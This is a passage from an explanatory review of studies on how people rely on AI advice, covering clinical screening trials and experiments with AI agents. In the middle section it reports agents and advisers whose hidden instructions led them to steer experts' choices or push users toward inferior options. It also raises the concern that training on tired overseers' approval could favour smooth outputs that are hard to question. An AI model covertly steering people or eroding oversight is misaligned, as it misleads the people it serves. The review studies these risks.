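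Cited evidence may be more useful, because it gives people something about the case itself to check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. For each claim, participants could open the two documents the AI had used before choosing to use its verdict or do more research. One group also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read its reasons for being certain or uncertain, and a third got no real explanation.

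People used correct verdicts 73 per cent of the time and wrong ones 36 per cent, with no significant difference between the groups. They said the documents had informed 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source. Written explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened all the documents, but only 55 to 57 per cent did when they had one.

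All three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance, but it suggests that written reasons add little once people can read the evidence. The documents were one click away in the same window, whereas Warren and colleagues note that only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources in earlier studies that offered them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

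Another approach is to change when people see the advice. A doctor might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three measures on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and gave reasons for its suggested substitutes. Some people saw this advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

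| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. It also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the rounded figures, people were right on about 72 per cent of the other meals when they saw the advice at once and about 67 per cent with forcing. The forcing measures therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. No measure did significantly better than the others.

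People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the system more, and those who most wanted to use it again, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Choosing a design by asking users what they like could therefore increase overreliance. The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct substitutions from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among those low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

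### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

The simulated AI in the meal experiment was equally reliable throughout. Deployed software can become less reliable, for example after a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on, and hospitals often count on doctors to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether they do. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

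The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per cent on the next ten, 50 per cent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

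The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last ten. At first, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Later they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than people judging without it. The AI therefore made their decisions less accurate for most of the experiment.

On the last ten recordings, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so people must often have given up a right answer. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the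 advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the software.

Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

A real fault might be harder to notice, because it could develop over months and affect only some patients, or easier, because a doctor could also compare the AI's answer with the patient's symptoms and other test results. The AI's reliability fell in the same order for everyone, and the mismatched pictures may have confused people in the last ten. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a first answer as a safeguard, particularly since the trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in doctors' overall scores between the two orders. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor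 the software themselves, because they can compare results across many patients.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is simpler than an explanation and may do more good. Bansal and colleagues divided the AI's answers on the beer reviews into a more confident half and a less confident half. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the first half and 18 of the 25 in the second. If a person followed the AI on the first half, ignored it on the second, and was right on 82 per cent of the second half, the average for people working alone, they would get (24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50 = 89 per cent right overall. People who saw the confidence scores did get 89 per cent right, but they may have done so in some other way. Nobody saw the AI's answers without the scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

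The scores were informative because the researchers had adjusted them using a separate set of reviews. The model's original confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5-mini was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and scores like that don't help a person tell which answers are right.

Bansal and colleagues also tried combining confidence with explanations. When the AI was unsure, their "adaptive" version highlighted the case both for and against its answer. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended. This could make them more accurate only if they also found better answers, and their final accuracy did not improve.

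People respond to confidence scores even when the scores are useless. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was wrong equally often when it displayed high and low certainty. Participants still used 63 per cent of its high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of its low-certainty ones. The experiment used only eight claims, so differences between them may explain some of that gap. A hospital that displays such scores would still need to check them regularly against its own recent cases, since doctors may act on inaccurate scores.

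## Experiments with AI agents on questions that have no single right answer

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave an answer and a person accepted or rejected it. An AI agent does more of the work itself, carrying out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing and running code, and reporting the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session the person gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions by the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work.

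Many planning decisions have more than one reasonable answer. Researchers cannot score a person's reliance on an agent's advice in these decisions as appropriate or inappropriate, because that depends on whether the advice was right. They can still vary the advice at random to find out whether it changes people's choices. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

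### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 professional analysts who worked in causal inference, which estimates how much difference something like a policy or a drug has made. The research took place at Anthropic, which also makes the agent used in the study.

The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and end it otherwise, but had not said how to measure productivity. To estimate the gain, each analyst had to make four choices between defensible options. The last column of the table gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured, and comes from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*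 (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the two groups directly, adjusting for their differences | 82% |
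| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% |

These choices could decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs by 4 per cent. The increase in yield per hectare would clear the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1 per cent.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers call this preference the agent's lean. A fifth flip set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view and make the strongest case that the data allowed. It could not lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the leans.

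### What the analysts chose

Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched its lean about half the time. They matched it on 86 per cent of the four analytical choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the effect as a flip rate. If the two options are A and B, then

flip rate = share choosing A when the agent leans to A − share choosing A when it leans to B

The average flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 83. This is the same result as the 86 per cent figure, since 50 + 72/2 = 86. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72 per cent of the choices would have followed the agent's leaning, and the other 28 per cent would have been the same regardless.

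The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured ending it. The estimated effect is 17 percentage points (the percentages above are rounded), with a p-value of 0.069, so it may be due to chance. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so they had less left to decide.

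The agent probably influenced the recommendation more through the earlier choices. An exploratory analysis using only which way the agent leaned on those four choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 per cent is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict.

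In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. These analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent when it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 points. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan. The agent then argued for changing two of the choices, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation".

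Such reversals were a small part of the total. In about three quarters of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, according to the German technology site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent may therefore have given analysts an opinion more often than it changed one they already held.

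### How they explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained each of their choices without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

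Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices were also about as confident in the recommendation as the others, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100. A manager could hardly have told from the analysts' confidence or explanations which choices the agent had decided.

The analysts may still have been aware of its influence. The survey asked for reasons, and someone persuaded by a colleague's argument may well repeat it without naming the colleague. An older experiment described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives clearer evidence of people misjudging what influenced them. Researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

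### Analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used the agent found serious errors of method or coding in six of these 11 analyses and in three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

This comparison is not randomized. According to 新智元, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools. With so few people, the true rate of serious errors among analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23 to 83 per cent. The gap is still large enough to suggest that taking the agent away could add errors that outweigh the gain in independence.

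How people use an agent may matter as much as whether they have one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less.

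In Anthropic's session data, each instruction from an expert led Claude Code to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. But these were everyday sessions in which experts and novices chose their own tasks. The strictest measure of success relied on signs such as code passing its tests, which can't show whether a judgment call was sound.

### Lost judgment or reasonable deference

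An analyst who sides with the agent on a choice between two defensible options has made no error. The analysts in the trial knew the methods but were new to farming, and the agent gave them honest reasons. They had no cause to suspect that a coin flip had decided which option it favoured. An agent's preference might reflect something useful about the data when it isn't set at random, and changing one's mind after a good argument is often sensible.

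However, the agent would have argued just as hard for the other option if the coin had landed differently. Its good argument was therefore no evidence that its option was better, and an analyst could have discovered this by asking it to argue the opposite. The choices also mattered to the board. A board that sees only one estimate does not learn from the report that another competent analyst might have recommended the opposite.

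An analyst working alone could leave that out too. But analysts who work separately may make different choices, so a second opinion can reveal that the answer depends on those choices. If both use the same agent, the second opinion may just repeat the first. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

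Other evidence on this danger is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares agents' statistical models with 342 built by human analysts, across 174 decisions about method. In about 857,000 comparisons, no two models matched on every decision. The paper concludes that AI could make research more standardised in some respects and more varied in others.

Calling deference reasonable also assumes that people would resist if the agent's option were clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that casts doubt on this. They asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an option the researchers had designed to be inferior.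 These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight, and at least three quarters of their users still called them helpful. The participants were not experts, and unlike the agent in the farming trial, these advisers did not have to be honest.

The trial gives good evidence that analysts let an agent make choices that the data didn't determine. It gives weaker evidence that they had lost the ability to judge, because it can't distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who accepted its choices without being persuaded.

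### How far the trial can be generalised

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, and registering late makes it less effective. The delay casts little doubt on the 72-point effect, but it is another reason to be cautious about the 17-point effect on the recommendation.

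The trial used a single task with artificial data, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. People who know an industry well might have firmer views on how to measure its productivity. IT之家 reports that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

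The agent was also instructed to take a side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent without that instruction might do so more often, so the 86 per cent figure for how far analysts followed the agent could be lower in ordinary use.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) proposes that users put similar requests in a file of standing instructions, so that the agent would point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

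The trial did not test these ideas, since every analyst had an agent that argued for one side. Its results suggest that asking first would help only a little. The coin made the agent equally likely to agree or disagree with analysts who had already taken a side. Based on the switching rates, these analysts would end up on the agent's side about 77 per cent of the time (half of 60 plus half of 94), compared with 86 per cent for all choices. Analysts who speak up early may also hold firmer views than those who have to be asked.

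Deciding before seeing the advice was not a reliable safeguard in the meal and heart-sound experiments, which had right answers. Asking people to answer first also gives the agent their opinion, which it may then repeat, as the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues seemed to do.

Bansal and colleagues found that adaptive explanations, which gave evidence on both sides, reduced agreement with the AI but not errors. On a question with no right answer, reducing automatic agreement could be worthwhile in itself. Researchers could test whether presenting both sides has this effect by repeating the farming trial with agents that had to make the case for each side before recommending one, and checking whether the flip rate fell.

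People may welcome an adviser that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (November 2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's values and infer which decision those values favoured. The advisers differed in whether their conclusion and their reasons matched the person's values.

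| Adviser's conclusion | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Did not match | Matched | 40% |
| Matched | Matched | 31% |
| Matched | Did not match | 29% |

For someone who valued friendship above achievement, the most popular adviser might recommend skipping the party because a lasting friendship does not require overextending oneself. Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted an alternative based on something they cared about. However, the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, so some people may already have preferred the other option.

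This preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. They could also decline to use any adviser, and did so 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The study measured which adviser people chose, so it does not show whether any adviser would have changed a decision.

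### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to do it

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and the person overseeing it usually has their own work to finish. Repeated approval requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and her colleagues expect overseers' skills to fade, and add that newcomers may never learn the work well enough to spot a mistake.

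The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth summaries that are hard to question.

Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with earlier research on automation, developers' own accounts of fading attention, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the decline plausible, but the feedback loop is still a hypothesis because none of the evidence tracks the skills of people who oversee agents for months or years.

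One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but does not show that people can't get better at it. Another objection is that clearer explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired overseer may not read them carefully.

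Their proposed remedies include recording one's own view before seeing the agent's, regularly working without AI, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and they have not tested the remedies on people overseeing agents. Planted errors would not have revealed the deference in the farming trial, because neither option was an error. To detect that deference, an employer would have to vary which option the agent favoured and see whether its analysts' choices changed too.

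## Clinical trials and hospital records

Experiments with written cases and old scans can't show what happens to patients afterwards. In breast screening, researchers can follow women for years and count the cancers that a reading missed. The fullest test of this kind is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each scan.

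### How MASAI divided the reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a mammography screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading.

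In the AI arm, the software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software therefore replaced the second radiologist on most scans. It also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists as they read. It never cleared a scan by itself, as some deferral rules allow.

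*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the scans went to a single radiologist. That makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45 per cent. The actual reduction in reading workload was 44.2 per cent, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Reading time could fall by less if radiologists take longer over scans that nobody else will read.

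### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Readers missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, where they were visible, and others grew quickly afterwards. Researchers count interval cancers because finding more cancers at screening does not always help. Some cancers grow so slowly they would never cause harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment.

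| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether a new arrangement was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a 20 per cent increase in the rate of interval cancers, or about 0.35 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement met the non-inferiority criterion.

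The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one arm and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doing no worse is still a useful result, though, because the arrangement saves almost half the readings.

### Where the extra sensitivity came from

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity follows from the two cancer rates in the table:

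with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The second figure differs slightly from the table because the inputs are rounded. If the AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4 per cent, which is about two thirds of the gain. Extra cancers found at screening raise sensitivity even if they would never have caused harm.

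Screening in the AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the arm had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening, or later, or never. Finding a cancer one screening round earlier can still spare a woman harsher treatment.

There is some evidence against overdiagnosis as the main explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often suspected of being harmless. The AI arm had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48),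 but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

### What MASAI cannot separate

The trial tested the triage and the marks together. The marks may have helped each radiologist find more cancers, while the loss of a second reader meant a few were missed. Alternatively, the triage may have produced most of the benefit by directing attention to the riskiest scans. Separating the two effects would require a trial with four arms: triage alone, marks alone, both and neither.

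AI-STREAM, a Korean study, offers limited evidence on software support without triage. Korea's screening programme uses one radiologist per scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection in the study was 5.70 per 1,000 with the software and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The study was not randomised, and a single reader has more to gain from a second opinion than a pair does.

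MASAI also had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well with less work, but it does not test complementarity. It used one product in one country. Swedish women are due for screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Where the gap is three years, as in Britain, a missed cancer has longer to grow.

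The cut-off score may need adjusting from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's software ran in the background at 12 British sites, without affecting anyone's care. The live scans differed enough from the older ones that the thresholds needed resetting. A cut-off that sends a tenth of scans to two readers in one hospital could send many more or far fewer in another.

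### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but let radiologists choose whether to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, each using either the usual viewing software or an AI viewer from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The researchers counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her readers used the AI viewer.

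The viewer tagged the least suspicious 57 per cent of scans as "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist read these most suspicious scans without help, and the viewer showed an alert only if they judged a scan clear. The alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

Radiologists saw the "normal" tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. The AI group therefore had more of the easy scans (59.4 per cent tagged normal, against 53.3 per cent in the control group), so a simple comparison would make the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

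Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to deal with this. They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the tag. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
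| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raised the AI group's lead in detection from about 8 per cent to 17.6 per cent (interval 5.7 to 30.8) and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The tag can't explain the change in recalls, because a group with more easy scans should have had fewer recalls before the adjustment. The change presumably arose because radiologists who used the AI viewer a lot differed from those who seldom used it.

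The result held after several checks, including further adjustment for age and breast density. But weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist switched viewers because a scan looked odd, the bias would remain. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work across many sites and radiologists, but weaker evidence than MASAI of how much it helps. It also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis, because 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were in situ and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

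PRAIM recorded how radiologists responded to individual alerts, which few trials report. They saw the safety-net alert on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those were cancers until the follow-up is complete.

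The "normal" tags raise the opposite concern, that radiologists might stop looking carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The lower rate could reflect automation bias, but 45 cancers are too few to tell, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with tagged scans (12 against 11 per 1,000), which doesn't look like inattention.

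*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's screening programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and reading workload fell by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

### Which reader the British trial replaces

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should give firmer answers. It began on November 23, 2026, and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three arms. The researchers randomise whole clinic days, so all women who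 attend a centre on the same day are in the same arm.

| Arm | Who reads the scan |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two human experts |
| AI as second reader | One human expert, then the AI |
| AI triage, low likelihood of cancer | One human expert who knows the AI's result |
| AI triage, high likelihood | Two human experts who know the AI's result |

Human arbitrators settle disagreements in every arm. In the triage arm they also review every scan that the AI rates as very likely to show cancer, whatever the readers think.

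The AI can therefore replace only the second human reader. In one arm it does so on every scan it can read, and in the other only on the low-likelihood scans. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That can hardly apply to a scan that one expert and the AI both classify as clear, since no second person looks at it. Women who don't want AI involved can opt out and have two experts read their scans.

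The trial looks for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, a figure based on MASAI, and allows no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product, so the results should depend less on a single company's software than MASAI's do. Results on interval cancers will come later because British women wait three years between screenings. The health service may have to make a decision based on the main results before it knows whether the extra cancers were clinically important.

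Replacing second readers with AI would free some of the radiologists' time, but not soon. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### The case for separate roles

Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) argue in *Beyond Assistance* that radiology should stop treating AI mainly as an assistant. They reason that if doctors are so bad at combining an AI's opinion with their own, it is better to give doctors and AI separate tasks. Rajpurkar also worked on the chest X-ray experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy.

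They describe three ways to divide the work between radiologists and AI. The AI can go first, for example by gathering the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave later steps, such as drafting the report, to the AI. Or the AI can handle the clear cases by itself and pass the complex ones to radiologists. Hospitals could combine the three and would need to test them locally.

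In the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening trial, one radiologist and an AI reading separately found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0 to 9), while the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer (interval 7 fewer to 4 more), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the scans the AI tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 57 per cent, with detection still 16.7 per cent above the control group's and recalls 15 per cent below. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found on those scans would have been missed.

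Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a similar calculation on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Triage by AI could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. If one radiologist had still read every scan, the saving could not have exceeded 50 per cent, so many women would have had no human reader. Both calculations assume that radiologists would judge the remaining scans as they did before.

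Assistance has not failed in every study. MASAI combined ordinary assistance with a changed division of roles and had good results. The safety net in PRAIM was also a form of assistance, offered after the radiologist had made a first judgement. The X-ray experiment may therefore show that displaying probabilities beside a scan is a poor form of help, and other forms may work better.

Separate roles also require the AI to recognise which cases are clear. Mammography software seems to do this fairly well, but GPT-5-mini did not in the test on 1,886 questions. In MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH, at least one human reads every scan, so none of them tests letting the AI handle clear cases alone.

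### Detection without AI after AI arrives

Bainbridge's warning about fading skill may apply to doctors who work with AI every day. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial that assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI.

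The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

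The drop in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill is only one of several other possible explanations. Nobody randomised patients between the two periods, and they may have differed in ways the records don't show. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests that something else, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

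Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. The difference matters because a doctor can recover attention faster than skill. A stronger study would randomise doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more and then test all of them without it.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

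The trials of language models described earlier used written cases. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI took part in the research.

AI Consult ran in the background while the clinician filled in the patient's record. It checked each stage and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for something worth considering and red for a possible serious error. Unlike the doctors in the first GPT-4 trial, the clinician did not have to prompt it. The clinician made the final decision.

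Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records and found relative reductions of 16 per cent in diagnostic errors and 13 per cent in treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The reviewers relied on what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that reads the record may encourage fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. There was no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards.

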